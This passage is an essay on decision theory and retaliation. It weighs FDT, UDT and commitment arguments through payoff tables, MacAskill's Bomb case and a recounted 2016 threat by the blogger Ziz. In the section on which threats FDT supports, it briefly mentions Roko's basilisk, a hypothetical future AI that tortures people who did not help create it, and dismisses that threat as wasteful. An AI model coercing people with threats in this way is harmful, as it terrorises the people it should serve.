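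A smaller punishment would reduce the harm from both mistakes and reprisals. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* proposes treating a wrong as a debt that the wrongdoer owes, which limits what the victim may demand. Player 1 gains 10 by grabbing, so a penalty of just over 10 would deter him if he were certain to suffer it. If the chance of suffering it is *p*, the penalty has to be above 10/*p*. He has 17 in total, so a penalty short of total retaliation is enough if *p* is above 10/17. If he paid the debt to player 2 instead of simply losing the money, she would get back the 10 he took and would no longer be retaliating at a loss.

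Player 1 can also respond to a convincing threat by preventing player 2 from carrying it out. If disabling her means of punishing him reduces his payoff by less than 10, he prefers to do that and grab 17 rather than share for 7. Player 2 then loses her defences as well as the 10, which is all she would have lost if she were known to accept grabs.

He has an even stronger reason to act early if her threat is going to become more effective. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had participants play a game with two rounds of bargaining between a rising power and a declining one. In each round, the rising power made an offer, and the declining power accepted it or fought. Between the rounds, the rising power became more likely to win a fight. Participants fought fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller.

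Finally, a policy of retaliation deters only people who can tell when it applies to them, see that complying is in their interest, and have some evidence that people like the threatener follow such a policy. Criminal law can meet these conditions because it defines offences publicly and courts enforce it publicly. Mutual nuclear deterrence is at least simple to understand. An angry mob does not meet the conditions, because nobody can predict whom it will attack or why.

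Fiona's ideal policy is almost as hard to predict as the mob. She punishes 60% of grabs, excuses accidents, and excuses reckless players unless they became reckless on purpose. Each refinement reduces her losses if player 1 still understands her, but also makes her harder to predict. Suppose he could foresee her response 80% of the time if she punished every grab, but only 55% of the time under a subtler rule that punished nearly as often. Punishing every grab would give her an average payoff of 10.4, while the subtler rule would leave her worse off than never punishing.

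### Which threats FDT supports

Whether a threat is worth adopting depends largely on how much the agent gains when it works and loses when it fails. If some opponents ignore the threat and the rest predict perfectly, the threat is worth adopting as long as the share who ignore it is below gain ÷ (gain + loss).

| Threat | Gain when it works | Cost of carrying it out | Share who ignore it must be below |
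|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 punishes grabs | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| The same, if player 1 then does her a harm of 7 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The baron reveals the affair | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A shop that prosecutes every thief at a small loss is in a position like player 2's. Thieves can find out about its policy, many will care, and each prosecution costs little compared with the thefts it prevents. An FDT agent running the shop would prosecute a thief even if that case lost money.

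The same formula applies to nuclear deterrence, where Kavka's nation threatens a harm no greater, or not much greater, than the one it hopes to prevent. If the two harms are equal and the nation gives all lives equal weight, a policy of retaliating causes less harm on average whenever fewer than half of the possible attackers would ignore the threat. An FDT agent would then have to kill millions of people if its threat failed, because the policy had looked better on average. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason to doubt that a policy's average result can justify the act.

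FDT does not rule out blackmailing others. A selfish FDT agent would blackmail someone who follows causal decision theory, because that person pays, but not another FDT agent, who would refuse, so that the blackmailer would only hurt himself.

An FDT agent would never threaten people whose behaviour cannot depend on whether it would carry out the threat. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. According to the entry *Roko's basilisk*, once such an AI existed, torturing anyone for past decisions would by default waste resources. Some decision algorithms could still follow through on such a threat, but only if both sides shared a great deal of information and trust. According to the entry, they do not appear to.

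A milder form of the same problem arises in an ordinary quarrel between near-strangers. Suppose someone says "I would retaliate" to a person who barely knows her, and he wrongs her anyway. If he could predict her response barely better than chance, a policy of retaliating would not have protected her, so under FDT she should let it go.

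## Whether an agent can be bound by a commitment it never made

Under FDT, Fiona would punish a grab even if she had never signed a contract, hired an agent or made a resolution. It is enough that committing to punish would have been a good idea. Most people who say "I would retaliate" under pressure have made no such commitment either, so it matters a great deal to them whether FDT is right about this.

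The table lists three positions on the question, for a case where a policy of punishing grabs would have served player 2 best and player 1 has now grabbed.

| Position | What could lead player 2 to punish | If she never committed herself |
|---|---|---|
| Only real commitments matter | An earlier act that removed the choice or changed its payoffs | She should accept |
| The best policy matters | The policy that looked best beforehand includes punishing | She should punish |
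| A general commitment matters | She once resolved to do whatever it would have been good to commit to | She should accept |

### What a real commitment does

Schwarz takes the first position in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, where "binding" means turning one's later self into an automaton that is sure to carry out a plan. If player 2 binds herself to punishing, she blindly carries out the plan after a grab, without comparing 3 with 0 or making any decision. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents would bind themselves to taking one box if they knew about Newcomb's problem before the prediction. But he denies that anyone can rationally decide to take one box when the time comes. On his view, binding can explain why someone retaliates without making retaliation a rational choice. Someone who never bound herself still has the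 choice, and should accept the grab.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) discusses a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used to show the value of being able to bind oneself. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more leaves her slightly better off, because a single piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. Under standard decision theory, she should therefore take every piece, which leaves her with −9. If she could bind herself, she could stop after 100 pieces and keep her place in Eden and nearly all of the apple.

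Arntzenius and his colleagues blame the result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on standard decision theory. Meacham thinks this excuse fails because an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision. Her success doesn't help the Eve who lacks those options. Omniscience would also help Eve, but her lack of it doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice. Her inability to bind herself would be an excuse only if every theory led her to disaster.

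Meacham constructs one that doesn't, which he calls committal decision theory. It considers complete strategies, each of which fixes what the agent does in every decision she might face, and gives each strategy the score

sum over all outcomes of (initial probability of the outcome under the strategy × initial utility of the outcome).

Under this theory, the agent finds the strategy that is best by the probabilities and utilities she started with, and does what it prescribes for her present situation. She therefore does whatever she would have bound herself to do, without needing willpower, foresight or an actual commitment. The theory is very close to updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its present observations.

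Meacham concludes only that such theories look more attractive once the excuse has failed, and he admits that they have odd consequences too. One involves an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she expects she would start drinking. Someone who usually loses her nerve has the same problem with threats. Threatening and then punishing may be her best policy, but adopting it will do her little good if she won't carry out the punishment.

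### The bomb in the left box

The hardest case for the view that the best policy settles the matter comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). Suppose Fiona is the last person in the universe and has to take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated Fiona's choice, planning to put a bomb in the left box only if the simulated Fiona took the right one. The predictor left a note explaining that she did. The predictor's error rate is 1 in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict Fiona's choices again.

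Carl would pay the $100 and live, but Fiona takes the left box. If her decision procedure has her go left even when she sees the bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that and left the bomb out, which saves her $100. Judged beforehand, a policy of going left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while going right is almost certain to cost her $100. Going left is better unless that death is worse for her than losing about $10²⁶. The same reasoning applies at higher error rates. If Fiona would accept a 1 in 100 million risk of this death to save $100, she still goes left under FDT whenever the predictor's error rate is below 1 in 100 million.

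MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain what each option will bring her should take the one that brings the most, and she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to work that out. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of outcomes, and answers that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

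Player 2 faces the same kind of choice after a grab. She knows exactly what each option is worth, and FDT may still recommend the worse one. Bomb excludes anger, reputation, future opponents and anything else that might make this seem sensible, and the loss is far greater.

Abram Demski, who defends these theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. He thinks an agent should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone looks in the boxes. By that standard, the odds favor going left by a trillion trillion to one. He compares Fiona to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that it was a bad bet. He also describes the disagreement in terms of game theory, treating Bomb as a game with one player and some chance moves. UDT picks the strategy with the best average result over the whole game, and it drops subgame perfection, which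 would rule out taking a box that visibly holds a bomb.

The comparison with the gambler leaves out an important difference, which is that he has already lost his stake, while Fiona can still keep hers. A gambler who could take his money back after seeing a losing roll would be foolish to leave it on the table. Demski could answer that no casino would accept a bet from someone it expected to do this. That is true, and it gives the gambler a reason to be someone who pays his losses, but it doesn't explain why he should pay once the casino has mistakenly let him play.

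Other defenders say that Fiona, for all she knows, might be the predictor's simulation, in which case going left harms nobody and saves the real Fiona $100. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique from June 2026, answers that we can stipulate the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is real. In any case, a selfish simulation would have no reason to save somebody else $100.

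A commenter on MacAskill's post who normally reasons with UDT concedes that it can't represent someone who cares about herself but not about her copies, and that such a person might sensibly go right. Another commenter objects that before she opened her eyes, even she would have wanted to bind herself to going left. The first commenter replies that such a person could say "no binding commitment was in fact made", and admits to having no clear answer to that.

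Fiona sees the bomb only because the predictor made an almost impossible mistake. The 2026 critique also describes a case in which the predictor is usually right. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor forecasts, with 99.9% accuracy, which of them would painfully cut off a leg thirty years after waking. The predictor wakes only those people. By FDT's reasoning, someone who has been awake for thirty years should now cut off her leg, although doing so can't affect whether she was woken. Schwarz gives a similar example, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends that the man have children, because if it recommended against having them, he would probably never have existed.

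Retaliation is more like Bomb than like these cases. The person who cuts off her leg got something in return. So would a traveller stranded in the desert whose rescuer drives her to town only because he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. Under FDT she should pay, and she is still better off than if she had never been willing to, so paying would pass something like Gauthier's 1994 test. Fiona gets nothing for burning, and player 2 gets nothing for punishing a grab that her policy failed to prevent. One can therefore accept FDT's advice about debts of this kind and reject its advice about failed threats.

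MacAskill proposes applying causal decision theory to everything that can be better or worse, including acts, characters and rules. The right sort of person might then be one who retaliates, even though each act of retaliation is wrong. Demski replies that an agent using causal decision theory would often have reason to replace it with FDT, while an agent using FDT would have reason to keep it. This is an advantage of FDT when choosing which theory to build into an agent. But a theory can be worth adopting even if it is wrong to act on, as with Kavka's deterrent intention.

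### Committing to everything in advance

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, tries to keep FDT's practical advice without claiming that it is rational to burn to death. It asks readers to make a "great commitment" by resolving now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study when people should force their later selves to be irrational. In the post's version of Bomb, the safe box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The narrator longs to take that box, but chooses the deadly one out of loyalty to an earlier self. The author thinks FDT's supporters are closer to the truth, and offers the new framing mainly to make their conclusions easier to accept.

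The post calls the great commitment tautologically good, since it covers only commitments that are good to make. But a commitment can influence only predictions made after it. If the long-dead predictor made the forecast before the narrator committed to anything, the commitment came too late to keep the bomb out of the box, so there was no causal reason to include that case. According to the post, this hardly matters for humans, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they made the commitment.

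Schwarz has a more general objection to binding oneself in advance. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in an opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, so those who would have taken one box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. If the predictor and the demon are always right, a commitment to taking one box in the original problem gains $999,000 from the predictor and loses $1 million to the demon. The commitment is therefore worth making only if meeting the predictor is at least slightly more likely than meeting the demon, and Schwarz says we can't know which is more likely without more information about the world.

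A commenter replies that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. This seems right about keeping promises, but less so about carrying out threats, because people avoid those known to retaliate. If player 2's commitment to punishing every slight drives away employers and business partners, she may lose more than she gains by preventing grabs.

The content of the great commitment is also unsettled. One reader asks whether making it means always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, which would have been a good commitment against anyone who gives in. The post leaves such questions to future research. But someone deciding whether to retaliate needs an answer, because she resolved only to do what it would have been good to commit to, and she still has to work out whether that includes this threat against this person.

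Another commenter, sympathetic to FDT, doesn't want to concede that the committed agent is irrational while there may still be an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. One reader thinks that once the commitment has failed, someone facing the bomb should obviously not burn, since the whole purpose of following FDT was to avoid ending up there. The author, who supports FDT, agrees that its supporters owe an answer to this objection.

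The post gives someone who has made the great commitment and can keep it a reason to retaliate that doesn't depend on FDT being the correct theory of rational choice, but it gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to retaliate.

### The cost of ignoring what one learns

If player 2 should follow the policy that looked best beforehand, as UDT says, she may still use what she has learned since then to apply that policy, but not to reconsider which policy was best. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her original beliefs, she should choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy was always to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer.

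This protects player 2 from manipulation. Suppose she initially assigns a 90% chance to player 1 predicting her perfectly and being deterrable, and a 10% chance to him grabbing regardless. Before he grabs, she may see evidence that he is reckless. The table compares a policy of ignoring that evidence with a policy of accepting grabs because of it.

| Policy | If he can be deterred | If he is reckless | Her average |
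|---|---|---|---|
| Punish whatever the evidence | 13 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Accept if he seems reckless, and he can't fake it | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Accept if he seems reckless, and he can fake it | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If player 1 can fake the evidence, she does far better by ignoring it. Good's theorem (1967) is supposed to prove that making a better-informed decision never lowers expected utility. Schwarz argues that this is false, and the bottom row shows one way it can fail when other people respond to how an agent uses information.

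But an agent that protects its good commitments this way also protects the bad ones it made in ignorance. Suppose her 90% estimate was badly wrong and almost everyone she meets is reckless. She then gets 0 from nearly every grab when she could have had 3, and she keeps punishing however much evidence she sees, because she decided at the start to disregard such evidence.

Critics of updatelessness argue that this trade-off has no general solution. An agent that could never gain from a commitment device must already do everything it would have committed to. Apparently only a completely updateless agent can do this, and it must rely permanently on the beliefs it held when it knew least. An agent that lets some later information change its standard gives others a way to exploit it, or will sometimes wish it had committed in advance. Updatelessness also doesn't prevent commitment races, since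 two updateless agents may start with different beliefs.

One response is that an agent's original beliefs can include doubts about those beliefs. This helps, but the agent can only doubt in ways it has thought of, and in a complicated world it will have missed many possibilities. Another proposal is for the agent to keep looking for better policies as it has more time to think, while judging them all by its original standard. That would correct errors of reasoning, but not a mistaken standard. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) tried to make an agent slightly more responsive to new information so that it would not be stuck with uninformed commitments, but the commitment theory post says this probably doesn't work. Even the critics accept that many kinds of information may be safe to learn from, which might be enough in practice.

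For a human, it isn't clear which beliefs are the original ones. Meacham suggests three possibilities: the first beliefs the agent ever had, the beliefs she ought to have without any evidence, or the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. None of these would help someone much in a quarrel. A commenter on the commitment theory post suggests going back only to the moment before the agent learned that she would face the problem. Player 2 could apply that rule, but the answer would depend on what she believed at that moment, including any exaggerated idea of how well player 1 could read her.

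### Binding oneself by thought alone

The great commitment also requires that people can bind themselves just by thinking. The post gives the example of someone who gets up early because she told herself to, even though she doesn't feel like it. The author considers it an open question whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake.

People who discuss human precommitment cite pride, honour, duty and guilt as ways of holding oneself to a plan. Some also recommend practice, since people tend to act like the kind of person they believe they are. These can be strong, but they rarely bind anyone in Schwarz's sense, because someone lying in bed at six in the morning can still reconsider the plan to get up.

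A technique called self-blackmail gives an agent more to lose by reconsidering a commitment. Its inventor wrote commitments in a file, believing that breaking even one would destroy the file's power forever, so each commitment was backed by the value of all future ones. If player 2 kept such a file, she would lose something by backing down even if nobody else had heard her threat. This gives her an ordinary causal reason to punish, independent of FDT. That reason disappears if she won't need any more commitments, as might be true after a nuclear attack.

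The file worked for about half a year, until its inventor demanded too much of it on too tight a deadline. The inventor later decided that the method was a mistake, partly because the self who makes a commitment can't foresee everything that will matter to the self who has to keep it. Someone who resolves at New Year to exercise twice a week doesn't know how busy she will be in week four. Some services let people stake money on their goals and pay to rejoin after they fail, but the inventor thought using them was practice in being blackmailed. Small commitments, such as recording how much nicotine one uses, seem easier to keep.

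A less combative method is to look for an investment that makes sense only if the person will follow through. Someone who expects to exercise twice a week might buy equipment for a home gym. The equivalent for a threat would be the preparation that Klass's account suggests player 1 should look for.

Someone who says "I would retaliate" in answer to an unexpected question has usually done none of this. She may still retaliate out of pride, but she already had that motive, and her answer did not bind her.

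### What other people's predictions are based on

Whether FDT recommends retaliating depends on how the forecaster made the prediction as well as on its accuracy. MacAskill points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of FDT, its forecasts are merely correlated with people's choices, and the theory recommends taking both boxes.

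The same applies to threats. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to punish a grab because most people from her town would, and suppose such forecasts are right 90% of the time. That is well above the accuracy at which punishing became the better policy in the earlier calculations. But her reasoning after the grab doesn't affect his beliefs about people from her town, so under FDT she should accept. She should punish only if his forecast depends on how she would decide.

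Demski thinks the distinction may be less sharp than this. In his example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it still influences how they choose. A Scot who read it might then treat her decision as linked to the other readers' decisions, and through them to the predictor's idea of Scots, although Demski accepts that such a weak link may not change the forecast. The 2026 critique argues that the distinction itself is implausible, because if a genetic test and a simulation always give the same forecast, the right choice can't depend on which one the predictor used. FDT's supporters can reply that a person's genes would be the same whatever she decided, but the output of an accurate simulation would not.

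A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people constantly face problems like Newcomb's, because they judge one another's character before deciding whom to trust. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers. Someone with those concerns may retaliate without following FDT, and others may rightly expect her to. They are then predicting her temper and values. If she finds after a grab that she has no wish to punish, their expectation gives her no reason to.

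## A hedged threat in a 2016 conversation, and whether it bound the speaker

The blogger known as Ziz has described making a threat of this kind. Her undated post *Net Negative* recounts a week of conversations at a 2016 workshop on AI safety strategy. She was afraid that her efforts to help would do more harm than good, and she asked another person there to help her judge the risk. She told this person a lot in confidence so that the judgement would be accurate.

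As Ziz remembers it, the other person asked what would happen if they tried to get her out of the community around LessWrong anyway. She replied that it would be a betrayal to use what she had told them for that purpose. They asked what she would do, and she said she would "socially retaliate". They asked how, and she said she would probably write a critical post about them on LessWrong.

Half of her was surprised to hear herself say this and wondered whether she had just threatened someone with a false accusation. The other half thought the answer was obvious. She reasoned that "Deterrence was necessary" because if the right thing to do was always to surrender, the right thing would always lose.

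This is one party's later recollection. Ziz calls her memories old and frayed, expects she has some events in the wrong order, and qualifies parts of this exchange with "I think". Whether her answer bound her depends partly on single words such as "probably", which people rarely remember reliably for years. Her account doesn't say the other person ever did what she was warning them against, so the threat may never have been tested. She eventually published a critical account, *Net Negative* itself, but she explains that decision by things she came to believe later.

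### What else she said that week

Ziz made at least two other statements that week about things she had arranged or would do, and she is clearer about what kind of statements those were.

| What she said | How she came to say it | How she describes it |
|---|---|---|
| She would leave the community for good if at least two of three judges thought she would do more harm than good | She slept on the problem and woke up knowing what she would do | "a confident prediction not a promise" |
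| She would retaliate socially, probably with a critical post | She was answering one question after another | Surprise, followed by a defence of deterrence |
| She had a dead man's switch that would send out a message if she died | The other person was asking whether she felt safe | A bluff |

She called her plan to leave a "prediction" because, she says, she never made promises, but it looks much more like a settled intention. She had worked out where she would live, how she would wind down her online accounts and what she would tell people who asked, and she wanted the judges to spend at least a full day assessing her first. On Bratman's theory, we would expect such preparations from someone who intends to act. She reports no similar planning for the threat, such as thinking about what the post would contain, who would believe it or what it would do to her own standing.

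The threat is unlabeled and could be a prediction, an expression of intention, a sincere threat or a bluff. She bluffed about the dead man's switch, which makes the last possibility harder to dismiss.

"Probably" may also have applied only to how Ziz would retaliate. In her account, she said flatly that she would retaliate and hedged only when the other person asked how. A hearer could reasonably take the retaliation as certain and the post as its most likely form. The chance of some retaliation would then be well above the 10 in 17 that deters player 1, but the hearer would still not know how bad it would be. A few cold words to mutual friends would also count as social retaliation, and someone with a strong reason to break the confidence might willingly accept that.

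### The argument that she had to follow through

Timeless decision theory was in the air at the workshop, so one can ask whether it required Ziz to retaliate if the other person betrayed her. The argument that it did has three steps:

1. An agent that follows timeless decision theory does what it would have precommitted to doing.
2. Saying "I would retaliate" either makes a precommitment or reveals one that the speaker already has.
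3. So an agent that follows the theory and has said this must retaliate.

The argument may not apply to Ziz in 2016. She writes that she didn't really believe in applying timeless decision theory between humans. Still, she thought she was "maybe timelessly obligated" to rule out one drastic response to a bad verdict, because judges who feared it might be unable to decide honestly. The other person also appealed to the theory, arguing that people should let others adjust their values somewhat and expect the same in return. But in her account, Ziz defended the threat itself by talking about deterrence and did not mention the theory.

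Even if she had been a convinced follower, and both premises were granted, the argument would still have a gap. The first premise is about commitments that would have been good to make, while the second is about a commitment the speaker actually made. People can commit themselves to stupid things, and nothing in the argument shows that this commitment was a good one to make.

### What the theory asks of an agent

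In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky sums up his theory in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of the abstract computation it carries out. The sentence doesn't mention commitments, which are relevant only because an agent that chooses this way will often act as a committed agent would. The first premise is therefore true only if "what it would have precommitted to" means the commitment that would have served the agent best, rather than whatever the agent would have committed to if pressed for an answer, since a frightened or angry person might commit to almost anything.

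The closest thing to a defence of the stronger reading is in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, which describes these puzzles as a matter of "cooperating with your past self". But a person has many past selves. If someone spent a month deciding how to protect her confidences, her later self has a considered decision to cooperate with. Ziz disagreed with herself almost as soon as she had spoken, so it is hard to say which of her two positions her later self should cooperate with.

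Schwarz points out that an agent following FDT considers what would happen if the theory recommended a certain response, not only what would follow from giving that response once. This counts against a rule of carrying out every threat. If FDT were known to require this, anyone who wanted two followers to ruin each other could use leading questions to get a rash threat from one, then provoke the other into triggering it. A follower could protect herself by never answering hypothetical questions, but then she couldn't make threats at all. A rule that lets her disregard rash answers avoids both problems, so it would have been better to commit to that rule.

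### Whether the answer made or revealed a commitment

Schelling's buyer commits himself by signing a bet, whereas Ziz signed and staked nothing, and the conversation was private. Her answer could have committed her only by giving her something to lose or by changing what she would later want.

Ziz has also used self-blackmail, the more deliberate way of binding herself described earlier, but she doesn't say that she applied it to this threat. *self blackmail and alternatives*, a discussion of the technique, holds that binding one's future self is confused both psychologically and as decision theory. The decision-theoretic objection is easy to understand under FDT, because an agent that reliably follows the best policy doesn't need to force its later self to follow it.

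The other possibility is that the answer revealed a commitment she already had. This is more plausible for an ideal agent than for a person. An ideal agent asked what it would do after a betrayal can run the same decision procedure it would use after a real one and report the result, so its answer is as good evidence as seeing it act. A person may answer the same question by a different process, such as quickly checking how she would like to appear or trying to make the questioner back off. What she says matches what she would do only if the same process produces both. Her surprise suggests that the processes were different, or at least that she had no clear view of how she would decide.

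The first premise also makes the second unnecessary. If the first is true, an agent should do whatever it would have been best to commit to, whether or not it ever said anything. If retaliating for a breach of confidence had been Ziz's best policy, she should have retaliated even if nobody had asked her about it. Saying she would retaliate would not have made a bad policy better. An argument that her statement mattered would have to show that speaking changes which policy is best.

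### Three ways that words can matter to an FDT agent

What someone says can be evidence of their policy. Suppose half the people in player 2's position would punish a grab and half would accept it, and that 80% of the punishers and 40% of the accepters say "I would retaliate". The probability that someone who says it is a punisher is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. This is enough to deter player 1, who would have grabbed at 50%. But if everyone learns to say it, the probability returns to 50% and player 1 grabs.

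Evidence of this kind gives player 2 no reason to punish. If her policy is to accept grabs, her words were misleading evidence, and punishing player 1 afterwards would only make them look more reliable than they were. A hearer may be entitled to feel misled, but the complaint would be about what she said, not about her failure to punish.

Words can also put the speaker's reputation or self-respect at stake if she backs down. That would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to follow through, but Ziz probably had little to lose by backing down. She spoke to one person in private, and only that person would have known that she had backed down. But writing the post would have made the quarrel public and opened her to criticism for it.

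The remaining possibility, which depends on FDT, is that an agent may do best with a policy of honouring what it says. Most people can't read each other's decision procedures, but they learn fairly quickly whose word is reliable. At the 66% rate of sharing that followed threats in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, somebody who never carries out her threats averages about 9.6. Somebody who always carries them out averages 13 times the rate at which player 1 shares, so she does better only if a reputation for reliability raises that rate above 74%. An increase of eight percentage points seems achievable for someone whose opponents know her well.

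Even so, a policy of honouring one's words has to say which words it covers. Suppose player 2 sometimes blurts out a threat that she would not have made after thinking about it, and that carrying it out would cost her *c* instead of 3. She can adopt a rule of honouring these threats as well. Let *b* be the chance that player 1 shares because of the rule, and suppose he would otherwise grab. The rule gains her 10 when he shares and loses her *c* when he doesn't, so it is worth having if

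10*b* > (1 − *b*)*c*, which means *c* < 10*b*/(1 − *b*).

| Chance that the rule makes player 1 share | Honouring a blurted threat is worthwhile if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7 |
| 66% | 19 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 90 |

An improvised threat can bind an FDT agent, depending on how player 1 responds to such threats. If he takes her blurted threats as seriously as her considered ones, and would nearly always give way to them, she should carry them out even when doing so leaves her much worse off. If he tends to discount them, she should carry out only those that would do her little harm.

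For Ziz, the stakes on both sides of this calculation were probably large. She believed the community's work might affect the future of the world, so being forced out mattered a great deal to her, and so did any damage a public fight would do to that work. She had considered that the threat might make her someone who did more harm than good, and responded, "Too bad." If she thought the fight would do four times as much harm as staying in the community was worth, honouring the threat made sense only if it would deter the other person more than 80% of the time. If she thought the two were equally important, it had to work more than 50% of the time.

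Whether the threat was likely to deter them depends on how well they could predict her behaviour. They had spent days asking her searching questions, which is about as close as ordinary life comes to Newcomb's predictor. But earlier that week they had told her they were having a hard time modelling her. People who have trouble predicting her must rely heavily on what she says, so her words may deter them whatever she would later do.

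### An improvised answer

Two people argued about this exchange on LessWrong during a dispute over whether Ziz was honest. Her critic had quoted the threat against her and remarked that carrying out one's threats seems quite reasonable under timeless decision theory. Her defender objected that the quotation included only the surprised half of her and left out the half that meant what she said. The defender also denied that, under the theory, a person should treat her first answer to a question as a binding precommitment, especially when the answer includes "probably".

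The critic also argued that while most people's rash acts are usually just rash, one should expect Ziz to have thought hers through, because she supposedly follows a coherent decision theory and makes moves on game-theoretic grounds. Ziz's defender answered that people in live conversation often say things they only partly believe and haven't finished thinking about, and are then surprised by what they said.

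The defender seems to be right about this, because someone's enthusiasm for a theory of choice is weak evidence that any particular sentence of theirs came from applying it. In the LessWrong discussion of *my journey to the dark side*, for example, one commenter wondered whether Ziz had wanted the bad reputation she got from a badly received protest, since she seemed to act on game-theoretic ideas. Another commenter's description of the protest suggests that the people involved had lost control of it. Ziz also could not have worked out the answer properly in the time she had, because FDT and its relatives are not yet fully formalised and the formal parts take an enormous amount of computation.

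Critics of the three-step argument can say that her answer was improvised, that the other person drew it out with two questions in a row, that she hedged part of it, and that she had not chosen it from a range of policies. These are good reasons to deny that her words committed her, but they don't show that she should have let a betrayal go, because under FDT the best policy applies even to an agent who never chose it. Someone who accepts FDT would still have to work out, from the situation rather than from her answer, whether retaliating was part of her best policy.

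Ziz's later thoughts also matter, because a person can come to intend something she first said without thinking. Ziz went on to defend deterrence to herself in the same conversation, and if she had settled on retaliating by the end of the day, her improvised answer would have become a real intention. In her account, though, one half of her objected and the other half approved, and she doesn't report that they reached an agreement.

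### What Ziz took the theory to require

Her later comments under *Net Negative* show more confidence in this style of reasoning. She criticises people who behave like causal decision theorists, considering only what they can do from where they are. She thinks anyone who doesn't deliberately form principles, and keep to them "although the universe screams you're wrong", will become an agent that others can exploit. To avoid this, she says, a person sometimes has to drive straight in a game of chicken even when they can't see a driver on the other side.

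She also describes preparing for such choices by imagining living through the outcome she wants to prevent, and then through the one she expects to get by being willing to face the first. She regards this emotional preparation as part of making the choice for real.

The 2016 answer doesn't meet this standard. It surprised her, so it wasn't a principle she had formed deliberately after imagining the worst that could come of it. Even if these later comments are all true, they don't support the claim that what she said bound her.

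LessWrong commenters have disagreed about how to describe Ziz's view of retaliation. One thought she had misunderstood decision theory as telling people to retaliate aggressively all the time. Another thought this was unfair and offered a more careful version. Under a causal theory, people retaliate when it seems likely to make things go better. Ziz's view, according to this commenter, is that people should retaliate even when it will make things worse, as long as their retaliation is predictable enough that they never have to do it.

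The view depends mostly on this proviso, and a threat can fail it in two ways. The other party may not predict the retaliation, or may predict it and go ahead anyway. In both cases, even on this view, the retaliation happens and makes things worse. Someone who keeps having to retaliate therefore has evidence that her policy isn't deterring people as intended. Once or twice could be bad luck, but after that she should conclude that her opponents don't respond to her policy as she assumed. Under FDT, she should then change the policy, unless she has decided to ignore everything she learns.

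Several commenters have made related points about ordinary human conflicts. One says that Ziz's approach makes a testable claim about how far other people's behaviour depends on one's decision procedure, but doesn't give enough reason to believe it. The commenter adds that the game theory of escalation doesn't work when the people doing the harm aren't acting strategically. For example, an employer who passes somebody over because he has forgotten her name isn't testing her resolve. Another commenter speculates that people in extreme states of mind who think a lot about threats and blackmail can come to feel that everyone is modelling them far more closely than is really the case, partly because people use themselves as a template for understanding others.

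A further objection is that the theory shouldn't lead to such unusual behaviour. One commenter argues that what reasonably intelligent people do without much thought is already closer to updateless than to causal decision theory. People keep their word, return favours and resent being cheated, and they have little reason to behave very differently under a theory that endorses these habits. This seems too quick as a general defence of common sense, since people's habits also include feuding. But it suggests that anyone who derives a surprising duty to retaliate from FDT should check their reasoning.

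### Whether excusing the threat would spoil deterrence

A defender of the three-step argument can reply that deterrence depends on people keeping their word. If Ziz could excuse herself by saying she had been improvising, so could everyone else, and nobody would have reason to take a threat seriously.

The reply exaggerates how much reliability deterrence needs. Player 1 shares as long as he thinks the chance of punishment is above 10 in 17. Player 2 could therefore abandon up to about two in five of her threats and still deter him, if she carried out all the others and he couldn't predict which ones she would abandon. If he can tell improvised threats from considered ones, she can abandon every improvised threat without weakening the considered ones.

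A more serious worry is that once a threat has failed, the speaker has an obvious motive to remember it as improvised. If she alone decides which threats count, and only when it is time to carry them out, her opponents will expect her to excuse herself every time. An exception for improvised threats is therefore safe only if it depends on something the hearer could observe when she spoke. Such signs include hedging, speaking only because the other person keeps asking, and not repeating the threat the next day when given the chance. The person questioning Ziz could have gone back to her the next morning and asked whether she had meant it. Her plan to leave the community had already passed a similar test, since she presented it after a night's sleep.

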